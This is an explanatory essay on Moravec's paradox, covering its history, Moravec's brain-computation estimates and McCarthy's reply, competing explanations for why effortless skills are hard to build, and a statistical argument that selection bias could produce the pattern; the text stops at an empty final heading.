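# Moravec's Paradox and Whether Gaps in Common Sense Limit AI Risk

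## What is Moravec's paradox, and where did it come from?

Moravec's paradox is the observation that skills people find effortless tend to be hard for machines, while some tasks people find hard are easy for machines. It is named after Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, who gave the idea its best-known wording in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers can reach adult level at checkers or on intelligence tests comparatively easily, but that it is "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement.

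People now use the phrase for three different claims. The first describes what machines had and had not mastered by the late 1980s. The second is Moravec's evolutionary explanation for that record, which is that seeing and moving are very old abilities and abstract reasoning is a recent one. The third is a forecast of which skills machines will master next, and roughly when. The record may be accurate even if the explanation is wrong, and both may hold even if the forecast fails. Someone who cites the paradox to show that robots will stay clumsy is relying on the forecast, and facts about the computers of 1988 are only limited evidence for it.

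Common sense is the everyday knowledge of objects, people and situations that adults share and apply without instruction. Language models are neural networks trained first to predict text, using very large amounts of it, and then to answer and act. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Benchmarks are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare these systems with each other and with people. If the systems still lack common sense and physical skill, that might also limit catastrophic risk, meaning the chance of harm on the scale of mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over events. Whether it does depends partly on whether Moravec described a permanent gap or a temporary one, and his writings from the 1970s onwards leave little doubt that he meant a temporary one.

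### Programs that did calculus, robots that could not find a block

Artificial intelligence started with tasks that educated adults find demanding. In *Uncommon Sense*, a section of his 1986 book *The Society of Mind*, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, described a 1956 program that solved hard problems in mathematical logic and a 1961 program that solved college-level calculus problems. Arthur Samuel's checkers program at IBM, which adjusted its own scoring of positions, beat a Connecticut champion. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec reported that a chess program from Northwestern University had won the Minnesota Open the year before, and that an MIT system handled symbolic algebra and calculus better in many ways than most people experienced in those fields.

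Researchers ran into trouble when they attached cameras and mechanical arms to their computers. A camera picture reaches the computer as an array of numbers, about a million for a good picture, and none of them marks where the teacup stops and the table begins. The first hand-eye systems, around 1965, avoided most of this difficulty by working with bright cubical blocks on a dark tabletop. Even so, Moravec recalled in *Robots That Rove* (1984), they could only sometimes, with luck, locate a block and grab it, although their computers were more powerful than those that had handled chess, geometry and calculus.

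Mobile robots fared worse. In about 1970, Shakey, a robot built at the research institute SRI, needed about an hour to find a block and a ramp in a scene with only clean walls and a few large, smooth shapes. The Stanford Cart, Moravec's own research vehicle, steered through real clutter, but it moved one metre at a time and computed for about 15 minutes before each move. A journey of some twenty metres therefore took five hours, as long as the batteries lasted. Neptune, a successor at Carnegie Mellon, crossed a room in under an hour, which Moravec reported as progress.

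In *The Universal Robot* (1991), Moravec used chess to illustrate the contrast. Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played at grandmaster level, among the top hundred players in the world, but someone had to type in the moves. A robot to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would have been complicated and unreliable. Moravec roughly estimated that the average computer of 1991 was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow reasoning such as chess, and a million times less capable in perception, movement and the common-sense knowledge that goes with them. He did not strictly measure these ratios, and the last one rests on the brain estimates described later.

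Programs without a body had the problem too. Moravec's example was a medical diagnosis program that might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, because it contained no model of people, diseases or bicycles. The Cyc project in Austin, Texas, was trying to write everyday knowledge down as logic, and its staff estimated that the finished database would hold over one hundred million sentences. Each new fact can also interact with all the others, and the number of combinations soon overwhelms a reasoning program.

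### Moravec, Minsky, Brooks and Pinker

Moravec recorded this observation in a 1978 article, before the book that made it famous. He wrote that the most disappointing results had come in tasks "that humans do most naturally, such as seeing, hearing and common sense reasoning". Several other researchers made similar points in the 1980s, though they did not all mean quite the same thing.

Minsky's version is about self-knowledge. "In general, we're least aware of what our minds do best," he wrote in *Easy Things Are Hard*, another section of *The Society of Mind*. People notice simple processes that go wrong more than complicated ones that run smoothly, so Minsky argued that they cannot trust their offhand judgements about which of their abilities are simple. Someone stacking blocks into a tower, for example, does not pull a block out of the tower to use as the next one, and would hardly call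 this knowledge. The rule is that an object already serving one goal is not available for a new one, and Minsky added that no one knows exactly how human minds do this. On his account, the childish tasks had only felt easy, and researchers had planned their work around that feeling.

In Edge's *Expertise vs. Common Sense*, Minsky described the consequence for the field as a regression. Research had started with calculus and worked down through geometry and high-school algebra towards the problems that every normal child can solve. By 1980 the field had thousands of programs, each good at some specialised problem, but none that could do the kinds of things a typical five-year-old can do.

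Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, blamed the field's picture of intelligence. In *Flesh and Machines* (2002) he wrote that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated male scientists found challenging, such as chess, symbolic integration and proving theorems. They did not count things that children of four or five do without effort, such as telling a coffee cup from a chair, walking on two legs, or finding the way from the bedroom to the living room. Brooks had acted on this view in the 1980s, when he set out to build robots that sensed and acted without a layer of reasoning.

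The psychologist Steven Pinker supplied the slogan in *The Language Instinct* (1994), where he summed up what AI researchers had learned in three and a half decades: "the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard". This is a good deal stronger than what Moravec had said. Moravec compared particular skills at a particular time and wrote "comparatively easy". Pinker's slogan drops both the date and the hedge, so it reads as a general rule, and later critics of the paradox attack it in that form.

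### How much computing does sight need?

Moravec believed that much of the difficulty arose because computers were too slow, by an enormous and measurable factor, for the things that nervous systems do well. He argued this in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, an essay dated 12 May 1976, which compared the human visual system with the PDP-10, the Digital Equipment Corporation computer that most AI laboratories then depended on.

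The human side of the comparison begins with the optic nerve. It has about a million fibres, so Moravec treated an image as a million points, or pixels. Cells in the retina apply simple operations to such an image, for instance subtracting the local average from each point so that edges stand out. The visual cortex is about a thousand times as thick as the layer of cells that performs one such operation, and he assumed that it works as hard as the retina does, which makes a thousand operations per image. The eye handles about ten images a second. Hence:

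1,000 operations × 10 images a second = 10,000 operations a second, each on a full million pixels

On the PDP-10, a tightly hand-written program for one operation took at least 10 seconds on a picture of 256 by 256 points. That is about a sixteenth of a million, so a full-sized image would take 160 seconds. The machine fell short of human sight by:

10,000 × 160 = 1.6 million

Moravec then cut his estimate by a factor of ten, because a general-purpose computer can save work when a program doesn't need to apply every operation to every part of every picture. He rounded the result down to about 100,000 PDP-10s for sight alone.

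A second estimate in the same essay starts from neurons. Moravec assumed 40 billion of them, treated each as a switch that is either firing or not, and let each change state once a millisecond. That gives 40 trillion bits a second, which he put at about a million times the maximum power of the PDP-10. The ratio depends on which figure is used for the computer. Moravec gave 27 million bits a second as an extreme upper bound and 8.5 million after allowing for different sequences of instructions that lead to the same result. The lower figure makes the ratio nearly five million. He admitted that his assumptions about neurons were open to attack, and it is reasonable to treat both estimates as accurate to within a factor of ten at best.

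He based his forecast on the falling price of computing. In 1976, about $1,000 would buy a small computer somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, if ordered in quantity. Moravec expected the cost of computing to fall a hundredfold over the next five years and tenfold over the five after that. By about 1986, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million such machines, "putting human equivalence within reach".

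He repeated the exercise several times. The version in *Robots That Rove* contains a slip: 10,000 operations a second make 36 million an hour, but Moravec wrote 3 million, and so he arrived at a gap of 100,000 for vision where his own figures give about 1.2 million. By the 1990s he had moved to firmer ground, the retina itself, for which robotics had produced programs that do comparable work. The calculation appears in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, an online preview of his book *Robot*, and its unit is the MIPS, one million computer instructions a second. Robot vision programs took about 100 instructions to detect one edge or one movement at one point of an image. To match the retina, a computer therefore needs:

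1,000,000 points × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1,000 MIPS

The human brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that ratio gives 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second, for the whole brain. (The number 100,000 turns up in both calculations by coincidence. In 1976 it was a count of computers, and in 1998 it was a ratio of tissue volumes.)

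Most of the uncertainty comes from scaling up from the retina to the brain. This step assumes that brain tissue does as much computing per cubic millimetre as the retina, which is unusually orderly. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had scaled up by the number of neurons instead and got 10 trillion, a tenth as much. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) uses chess to support the retina-based estimate. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needs about 16,000 instructions per position, so Deep Blue's play was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS. This is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he found it plausible that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one thirtieth. But he had no separate measurement of that efficiency, so the chess result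 is compatible with many other estimates as well as his.

*Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec's own history of his forecasts, together with the original texts, gives this sequence:

| Year of estimate | Computing needed for human equivalence | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | A million PDP-10s, roughly 1 trillion operations a second | About 1986, for a million dollars |
| 1984 | A million medium-sized computers of the day | About 2004 |
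| 1988 | 10 trillion operations a second | 2020 to 2030, in a $10,000 computer |
| 1998 | 100 trillion operations a second | Before 2030, in a $1,000 computer |

In 22 years the estimate rose a hundredfold and the date moved four decades later, although part of the delay reflects a cheaper target machine. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, Moravec conceded that the household robots he had hoped for in 1988 did not exist, because the first small robot companies had failed to find customers. He called his timescale "probably too bold in the short run and too timid in the long run".

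### McCarthy's reply

John McCarthy, who founded Stanford's artificial intelligence laboratory and supervised Moravec there, answered the 1976 essay within three weeks. His *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), about a page long, argues that more processing power might be neither sufficient nor necessary. McCarthy saw no guarantee that the ideas then current would produce human-level intelligence or vision even with a billion times the power, a thousand times what Moravec was asking for. He also thought that existing computers, if programmed well enough, could already reach human-level intelligence and perhaps human-level vision. He allowed that the shortest path might well include Moravec's millionfold increase.

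Moravec had also written that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were known and only the machinery was lacking. McCarthy called this "simply false" and tested it against Moravec's own numbers. If sight takes a thousand operations per image and each takes 160 seconds, a PDP-10 should completely process one picture in 160,000 seconds, or under two days. McCarthy noted that Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. On the newer KL-10 the job would take 32,000 seconds, or about nine hours, so the brute-force solution "should be demonstrable".

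This is a good objection. Lack of speed can explain why a robot needs five hours to cross a room, but if a program still cannot make out what is in a photograph after two days, it is missing something other than speed.

The 1978 article contains material for an answer, though Moravec did not present it as one. His navigation program took several minutes to process each picture, and he often needed tens of pictures to tell whether a change had improved it, so one trial took hours. He could not reasonably try ideas that would make the program ten or a hundred times slower, because each trial would have taken days or weeks. Slow computers therefore make the missing programs harder to find by limiting how many ideas a researcher can test. The claim that processing power helps researchers find the right ideas is easier to defend than the claim that they already knew the solutions.

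Later hardware partly settled the dispute. Moravec's best evidence is the timing of AI's progress. The computing power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990, because laboratories bought cheaper machines and more of them. It then doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS by 1994 and 500 by 1998, and in those years computers began to read print, recognise speech and steer vehicles across the country. But the methods also changed in this period. Programs on the faster machines learned from examples instead of relying on rules that people wrote by hand. Faster hardware made that kind of learning practical, so it is impossible to tell from the dates alone how much of the progress came from speed and how much from the new methods.

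McCarthy was right that computing power would not be enough by itself. By the early 2000s several supercomputers exceeded 10 trillion operations a second, Moravec's 1988 figure for an entire brain, and in 2004 Virginia Tech passed the same mark with 1,100 linked Macintosh computers for about six million dollars. None of these machines had anything like human intelligence. The test was imperfect because, as Moravec noted, roboticists had no access to such supercomputers, and by then he had raised his estimate tenfold. The systems that now recognise objects and hold conversations need both hardware vastly faster than a PDP-10 and methods for training neural networks that nobody had in 1976.

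Later computers could not settle McCarthy's bolder suggestion that the machines of the 1970s would have been adequate with the right program. Nobody has written that program or shown that it cannot exist. Moravec later accepted that the question was open. In *Ripples and Puddles*, he wrote that humanlike intelligence might be possible on existing computers "in a highly abstract way", as the traditionalists imagined, or might exceed their capacity many times over. "We don't know," he wrote. McCarthy did not dispute the hardware trend. When Harvard University Press sent him the manuscript of *Mind Children*, he recommended publication, and his notes, *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), describe the extrapolations of computer power as "rather dull, though not inaccurate". He also wanted Moravec to be franker about the book's wishful thinking.

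### An order of arrival

McCarthy and Moravec both expected machines to catch up with people at seeing, moving and everyday judgement. McCarthy thought that good enough programs would close the gap, and Moravec gave dates for closing it. Moravec put his view most clearly in his 1998 paper, which compares human competence to a landscape, with arithmetic and rote memory in the lowlands, theorem proving and chess in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the mountain peaks. Advancing computer performance is a flood that slowly rises over this landscape. It had covered the lowlands half a century earlier and had reached the foothills by 1998. Moravec wrote that, at that rate, it would cover the peaks within another half century, or by about 2048.

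As Moravec held it, the paradox concerns the order in which machines acquire skills and doesn't put any skill permanently out of their reach. In the 1991 essay, he expected general-purpose robots with roughly the brainpower of a reptile between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn from reward and punishment between 2010 and 2020, and robots that rehearse a task in simulation before attempting it between 2020 and 2030. Between 2030 and 2040, engineers would combine these robots with reasoning programs, which he expected to be far beyond human level already. From about 2050, the resulting machines could replace people in every essential task.

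Moravec may be wrong about the dates in his timetable and about which abilities are hardest for computers, the highest peaks in his landscape. For example, he places social interaction beside locomotion on the summits, although a computer can attempt much of it through text alone. But his argument suggests a delay at most, and he did not present that delay as reassuring. In *Robots That Rove*, four years before *Mind Children*, he warned that even benevolent machines, once intelligent, would endanger human existence, because they could occupy the same "ecological niche" as people and would cost less to produce and maintain.

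## Why would effortless skills be hard to build?

Since Moravec proposed his evolutionary explanation, other researchers have revised it or offered different ones. Some address why a machine that sees or grasps is hard to build, and others why anyone expected it to be easy. They also lead to different forecasts. If Moravec's explanation is right, skills that evolved long ago should remain hard to build for a long time, but if the obstacle is a lack of training data, a company with enough money could solve the problem by collecting more.

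### Old skills and valuable skills

Moravec argued in 1991 that the survival of human beings and their ancestors had depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and that large parts of the brain had become efficiently organised for that work. The kind of reasoning chess requires is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Natural selection has had little time to improve it, so people are not very good at it in absolute terms, though before computers there was nothing better to compare them with. Abstract thought, Moravec wrote in *Mind Children*, is "not all that intrinsically difficult; it just seems so when we do it". An engineer building a walking robot therefore has to match a much more refined human ability than one building a chess program.

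Moravec had already looked for support in zoology. Most molluscs are shellfish that stay in one place, but octopuses and squid move about, and they have big brains and excellent eyes. They evolved these independently of us, since our ancestors split from theirs about a billion years ago, before brains or eyes existed. He concluded that moving around selects for intelligence because it exposes animals to constant surprises. This is decent evidence that natural selection strongly favored perception and movement, but it doesn't show that abilities that took a long time to evolve must be hard to engineer.

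A skill's age alone is also a poor guide to how hard it is to build. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Ege Erdil (2024), then a researcher at the forecasting organisation Epoch AI, gave the counterexample of basic communication, which is quite old, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. Erdil therefore set two conditions for a skill that evolution has optimised heavily. First, the skill must be old, because natural selection is slow. Even antibiotic resistance, which is enormously valuable to bacteria in a laboratory, can take hundreds of generations to predominate. Second, doing it better must have greatly helped individuals to leave descendants. Communication fails the second condition, since a gifted communicator gains little among companions who communicate badly. General reasoning is valuable but too new, while seeing and moving meet both conditions.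 *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) emphasises value, arguing that people's most innate abilities are the ones most critical for survival and not always the simplest.

The counterexample is weaker than it looks because Erdil compared bandwidth, and moving data down a cable is a different job from working out what a speaker means, which computers did badly for decades. He also acknowledged assuming that a better design was still available for natural selection to find. If evolution had found the best one early, the extra time would not have helped. Erdil treated AI systems' poor performance on some tasks as evidence, though not decisive, that long optimisation had helped. That makes the argument partly circular, because the difficulty it is meant to explain also serves as evidence for it.

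Another objection starts from Moravec's own belief that reasoning works only because much older sensorimotor knowledge supports it. In AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan suggested that there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning for a machine to acquire without that support. Early reasoning programs worked only in closed domains such as chess, which have fully specified rules and a clear test of success, and failed on messier problems. If Narayanan is right, reasoning in general is no easier to build than perception, and only a narrow part of it came early. Narayanan offered this as speculation, but it exposes a real tension in Moravec's account, which treats reasoning both as a thin layer that depends on everything beneath it and as something easy to build separately.

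### What fits in a genome

Moravec described the sensory and motor parts of the brain as encoding a billion years of experience. Inherited experience has to pass through the genes, and they have little room for it. Human DNA has about three billion base pairs, and each is one of four possibilities, which takes two bits to record:

3 billion base pairs × 2 bits = 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes

Erdil gives 400 megabytes, about half as much and close to what a single bit per base pair would yield. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, gives an upper limit of about one gigabyte. All of these are tiny beside the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections between neurons. Suppose that the strength of each connection takes one byte:

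100 trillion connections × 1 byte = 100 terabytes

That is about 130,000 times the capacity of the genome. Zador counted something else, the information needed to record which neuron each connection leads to. Picking out one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so the full wiring diagram needs 3.7 × 10^15 bits, roughly 600,000 times what the genome can hold. (Zador wrote "at least six orders of magnitude", which is slightly more than his figures give.)

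Erdil concluded that evolution cannot have set the strengths of individual connections in the brain. On this view, evolution could shape only the brain's layout, some basic instincts and a very good method of learning, so each brain has to acquire almost all its knowledge within a lifetime.

He also estimated how much computation the learning takes. Each connection is active between 1 and 100 times a second, and he treated each firing as roughly one arithmetic step of the kind that artificial networks perform. Computer scientists count such steps in FLOP, or floating-point operations. With 100 trillion connections, the brain performs the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^16 FLOP a second, and a person lives for about a billion seconds before the age of 30:

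10^14 to 10^16 FLOP a second × 10^9 seconds = 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP

The low end of the per-second range happens to match Moravec's 1998 figure for the whole brain. Erdil estimated that the leading AI systems of 2024 already used at least as much computation as a brain and much more data. Because they were still worse than people at many tasks, he inferred that the brain must have better learning algorithms for those tasks. The brain does not have better algorithms for every task, since many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy, which no person can do.

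The estimate spans a hundredfold range and treats a synapse as equivalent to an arithmetic step, which is uncertain. It also covers only one lifetime of learning and leaves out the evolutionary search that produced the brain's learning method. An AI developer has to do the equivalent of that search somehow.

Zador used nearly the same arithmetic with a different emphasis, arguing that animals don't learn most of their behaviour. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and spiders hunt without any practice. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and complexity, and a mouse raised by a foster mother of another species still digs like its biological parents. *Complex computation from developmental priors* adds the example of turtle hatchlings, which head straight for the sea. Animals like these have no time to learn from millions of examples.

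Zador argued that the genome doesn't have room to list every connection in a brain, so it holds rules for wiring one instead. A short rule can specify a network of any size. For example, "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" produces an endless grid. The rules set up the basic structure, and experience fills in the details. The first time young rats leave the nest, they form cells that respond to particular places, so the tendency to build a map is innate, but each rat has to learn the map of its own surroundings. Zador described evolution and individual learning as two nested loops, and pointed out that training an artificial network has to do the work of both.

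*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024), which Zador co-wrote, tested whether useful knowledge can fit through such a narrow channel. The researchers trained a network of about 600,000 connections to read handwritten digits, and it reached about 98% accuracy. A second network, with about 2,000 adjustable numbers, stood in for the genome. Given the labels of any two neurons, it produced the strength of the connection between them. The researchers alternated between training the large network and fitting the small one to it, over many rounds. The resulting "genome" was 322 times smaller than the large network, yet a large network built from it read 94% of new digits correctly before any further training, compared with 10% for guessing. With 1,038-fold compression, accuracy was still 79%. When the researchers shuffled the connection strengths,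 accuracy fell to chance.

So the size of the genome does not rule out inherited knowledge, and Erdil's picture of a nearly blank learner is too strong as a general description of animals. The experiment is still far from the human case, where the gap is hundreds of thousands to one and the tasks are much harder than reading digits. It also gives little support to the idea that a compressed genome makes a better learner. In a second test, with colour photographs, the networks started from a higher score but then improved at the usual rate. A network prepared for digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than a blank one, although early layers prepared on photographs helped with house numbers.

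The practical advice differs too. If the brain's main advantage is a better learning algorithm, more data and computation can partly make up for a worse algorithm, as Erdil expected for many tasks. Zador thought engineers should look for the wiring rules, and he doubted that scaling up the methods of 2019 would produce the intelligence of a mouse or even a spider.

### Skills that nearly everyone has

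People's surprise needs a separate explanation. Erdil argues that we judge how hard a task is by comparing the best performers with the typical one. Mathematics looks hard because some mathematicians are perhaps ten times as productive as others. Metabolism and walking seem easy because nobody has a metabolism ten times as efficient as a neighbour's, and nearly everyone can walk across a room. If a trait matters greatly for survival, individuals who are bad at it leave few descendants, so people differ least in the skills that evolution has refined most. On this account, chess seems harder than language, and language harder than controlling one's muscles, but the true order is the reverse. Moravec had made a simpler version of the point in 1991, writing that people fail to appreciate perception because every human being and most animals share it.

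Erdil turned this into a forecasting rule. He compared the median performer with the best among people with equal training, and expected machines to take over a task sooner when that gap was wider. He meant it as one signal among many. It isn't enough alone because people can perform alike either when evolution has perfected a skill or when the task is simple. For example, almost anyone can tell which of two lamps is brighter, and a cheap light meter can do it too.

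*A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (Schaal, 2025) applied the rule to about 19,000 tasks from American jobs. Three language models scored each task from 0 to 2 on how much trained workers differ at it, how much digital data exists, how little tacit knowledge it needs and how small the brain's advantage is. Drawing blood was an example of low variance, since trained staff do it about equally well, and devising trading strategies was an example of high variance. The scores show systematically what the theory implies, but they are not much of a test of it, because the theory was built into the scoring. Schaal told the models that high variance suggests evolution has not optimised the task.

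### Rules that people cannot state

The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". The economist David Autor named this Polanyi's paradox in 2014 and used it to explain why computers had replaced routine clerical and production work sooner than work that requires judgement or manual adaptability.

A conventional program is a list of instructions, so somebody has to spell out how to do the job. People can state the rules of chess or the steps of long division. They can also pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but they cannot describe the arrangement of eyes, nose and mouth they recognise, so a programmer has nothing to write down. Minsky's rule about not pulling a block out of a tower while building it is the same sort of knowledge. Someone eventually stated that rule, but there are a great many others like it.

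This explanation fits the failures of the 1970s and 1980s well, because programmers then wrote nearly everything by hand. It also implies that the obstacle should shrink once programs learn from examples, since nobody has to state the rules. The board game Go supports this. Strong players often cannot say why a position looks good. Evolution never selected for Go, people differ enormously at it, and its rules are simpler than those of chess, so by both the evolutionary and variance explanations, machines should have mastered it early. Yet a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and no program beat one of the world's top Go players until 2016, when AlphaGo, which had learned from large numbers of games, beat Lee Sedol. Searching ahead also takes more computation in Go because each turn offers far more possible moves, so unstated knowledge is probably only part of the reason for the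 19-year gap.

Philosophers and computer scientists still disagree about why people cannot state such knowledge. The sociologist Harry Collins argued that physicists could write out the rules for riding a bicycle in full, but no rider could calculate fast enough to use them. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) rejects this and argues that tacit knowledge is structurally impossible to write down. Its evidence is the record of expert systems, programs in which engineers spent decades trying to capture specialists' knowledge as explicit rules. It also cites the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who described skill as a continuous loop between body and world that fixed rules cannot capture.

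The failure of expert systems does not show that effortless skills are impossible to write down as rules, because the builders would also have failed if there were simply too many rules to write. Trained neural networks also complicate the claim that it is impossible. A network's skill is stored as a finite list of numbers that nobody can read as a set of rules, so computers may be able to store skills that people cannot put into sentences.

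Learning from examples helps only if the examples contain the knowledge, and people rarely write down what everybody knows. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (2026) describes text as a "low-bandwidth signal" for tacit knowledge, one that images and other kinds of input could supplement. It argues that a machine could in theory acquire physical intuition without a body, though a body would make the problem much easier to solve.

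Schaal's scores show how easily two meanings of "tacit knowledge" can be confused. Schaal measured it largely by seniority, asking whether a task calls for years of experience or suits someone at entry level. Recognising a face is a standard example of tacit knowledge, but it takes no professional experience. Tasks that scored high on tacit knowledge tended to score as easy to automate on the other three measures. This can look like evidence against Polanyi, but it is evidence about expertise at work and has very little bearing on the effortless skills in Moravec's paradox.

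### Data and answers that a machine can check

Another explanation, which doesn't rely on biology, is that machine learning works well when there are plenty of examples and an easy way to check whether an answer was right. These conditions need not depend on how a skill feels to people or how long ago it evolved.

Text meets both conditions. As *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) points out, people have put a huge amount of it on the internet over decades, and nobody has to label it because a language model trains by predicting the next word, which is already in the text. Chess also meets them, because a program can play millions of games against itself and the rules determine the result of each one. Photographs are harder to use because a person usually has to say what is in them. Zador mentions a system trained on more than ten million labelled questions and answers about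 images. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need nearly four months to collect as many.

Physical skills are hard to practice, and there is less data to learn them from. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) notes that action requires continuous control in real time, sensor data are noisy and incomplete, mistakes have physical consequences, and the world can't be reset for another try. Today's largest models learn mostly from fixed collections of text, images and video that people have gathered, and recordings of robots at work are scarce by comparison.

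Checking results can be the bottleneck even when data are plentiful. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan gives the example of legal reasoning. A program could produce millions of legal arguments, but it would have no immediate and accurate way to identify the good ones. He suggests that this kind of limit, along with how much there is to know about the world, may explain the difficulty of reasoning in open domains better than evolution does, but he gives no measurements.

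The availability of data explains only part of the record. The calculus and checkers programs of the 1950s and 1960s did not need large collections of examples, and most of their skill came from rules that programmers wrote by hand. Clear rules and a definite test of success still helped those programmers, but Polanyi's explanation accounts for more of that period. The data explanation also leaves out why some learners need more examples than others. A shortage of examples holds robots back because present methods need so many, while a colt manages with almost none. Explaining why the colt needs so few requires looking at what it inherited.

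### Language, image recognition and dexterity

The explanations agree about many skills, so only some cases help to choose between them. This is roughly what each implies about three abilities:

| Explanation | Fluent language | Naming objects in photographs | Dexterity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution: old and valuable skills are hard | Before perception and movement | Late | Late |
| Variance: skills that people share equally are hard | Later than chess | Late | Late for everyday handling, earlier for specialist work |
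| Tacit knowledge: rules that people cannot state are hard to program | Once programs learn from examples | Once programs learn from examples | Once examples of movement exist |
| Data and checking | Early, because text is plentiful | Once enough labelled photographs exist | Late |
| What happened | By about 2022 | Around 2012 to 2013 | Still comparatively weak in 2026 |

Image recognition is the hardest case for the evolutionary explanation, which implies that machines should have mastered vision, an ancient and vital skill, well after language, a recent one. Instead, the accuracy of object recognition rose sharply around 2012 and 2013, about a decade before chatbots could converse fluently on almost any subject. Narayanan notes that researchers had worked out most of the scientific ideas behind these systems in the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out, but lacked fast graphics processors.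 Large collections of labelled pictures arrived with the internet. A defender of Moravec can fairly reply that naming the object in a still photograph is a small part of seeing, and that an animal uses its eyes to move through a changing scene. That reply saves the explanation but makes it less useful, because nobody could have known in advance which part of vision would be easy.

Fluent chatbots arrived before capable household robots, which fits Erdil's version better. The abundance of text could also explain that order, so it cannot separate the two explanations. The chatbots' fluency does count against one of Zador's ideas. He reasoned that language and reason might be relatively easy to add "provided that the neural foundation is solid", because mammals had the basic organisation of the neocortex about 100 million years ago and modern humans appeared only a few hundred thousand years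 ago. He recommended the intelligence of a mouse as the nearer goal. Language models became fluent without first acquiring anything like a mouse's ability to run, forage and escape, though this does not settle whether lacking that foundation harms their judgement.

Comparing mathematics with law is a better test of how much checking matters. Both are recent in evolutionary terms, people differ widely in their ability at both, and both have left a large written record. But a computer can verify a formal proof, while a legal argument may not get a verdict for years, and other lawyers may then dispute that verdict. Machines should improve at both subjects at about the same pace if only evolution and variance matter, but faster at mathematics if checking matters as much as Narayanan suggests.

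Dexterity is the most cited example but the least useful for choosing between explanations, because nearly all of them predict clumsy robots. Handling objects is an old skill in evolutionary terms, and it is valuable, hard to describe and poorly recorded. The exception is the variance rule. Taken literally, it predicts that surgery will be automated before dishwasher loading, because surgeons differ more in skill. Erdil did not apply it that far and expected surgery to resist automation. It would be more informative to give robots about as much recorded experience of handling objects as a small child has. If they then did as well as the child, the main obstacle was a shortage of data. If they needed far more, as language models need far more words than a child hears, then much of the child's skill depends on what evolution built in.

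## Is the paradox true as a general rule?

The explanations above all depend on the paradox being a general pattern. Taken literally, Pinker's slogan implies that the harder a task is for people, the easier it should be for machines. Researchers could test this by measuring how hard each task in a sample is for people and for machines, then plotting the two against each other. If the rule holds, the points should slope downwards. In AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan argued in 2026 that nobody had ever run this test, and that the paradox actually describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on.

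### Tasks that researchers ignore

Narayanan divided tasks into four groups, with examples like these:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright an image is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing football |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Picking hit songs, predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Researchers mostly talk about problems like football and web search. Football interests them because people can play it, which shows that it can be done, and web search attracts investment because it saves people so much work. Programmers solve thousands of problems like tic-tac-toe without anyone commenting, and problems that neither people nor machines can solve get little attention because there is almost no progress to report.

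Ignoring two groups out of four can create a strong pattern out of nothing. Suppose that a task's difficulty for people, x, and its difficulty for machines, y, both run from −1 (very easy) to 1 (very hard). Every value is equally likely, and the two are independent, so their correlation over all tasks is 0. Now keep only the tasks where x and y have opposite signs, which are the ones that are hard for one side and easy for the other. By symmetry, x and y still average 0. Ignoring signs, each has an average size of 1/2, so their product averages −1/2 × 1/2 = −1/4. The variance of each is 1/3. Hence:

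correlation = (−1/4) ÷ (1/3) = −0.75

Someone who heard only about these tasks would see a strong reversal where there is no relationship. A milder bias produces a weaker reversal. If a share p of the tasks people discuss have opposite signs, the correlation is 0.75 × (1 − 2p), which is about −0.38 when p is three quarters.

Memory can produce the same illusion. People judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. People rarely recall that computers can add single digits, or that people and computers are both bad at forecasting geopolitics, because neither fact is surprising. A champion chess computer that can't pick up a pawn is much more memorable. This argument is older than Narayanan's, and its conclusion is that how hard a task is for people doesn't closely match how hard it is for machines. A task that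 is easy for people may be hard for machines, but its being easy for people is no reason to expect that.

Both arguments show how a false pattern could arise, but not that the pattern is false. The figure of −0.75 comes from assuming independence, and a biased sample would also show a negative correlation if the true correlation were negative. Selection also doesn't account for Moravec's own examples. The researchers who built the first hand-eye systems didn't choose coloured blocks because they expected them to be difficult, and the difficulty surprised them.

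### Newell's objection

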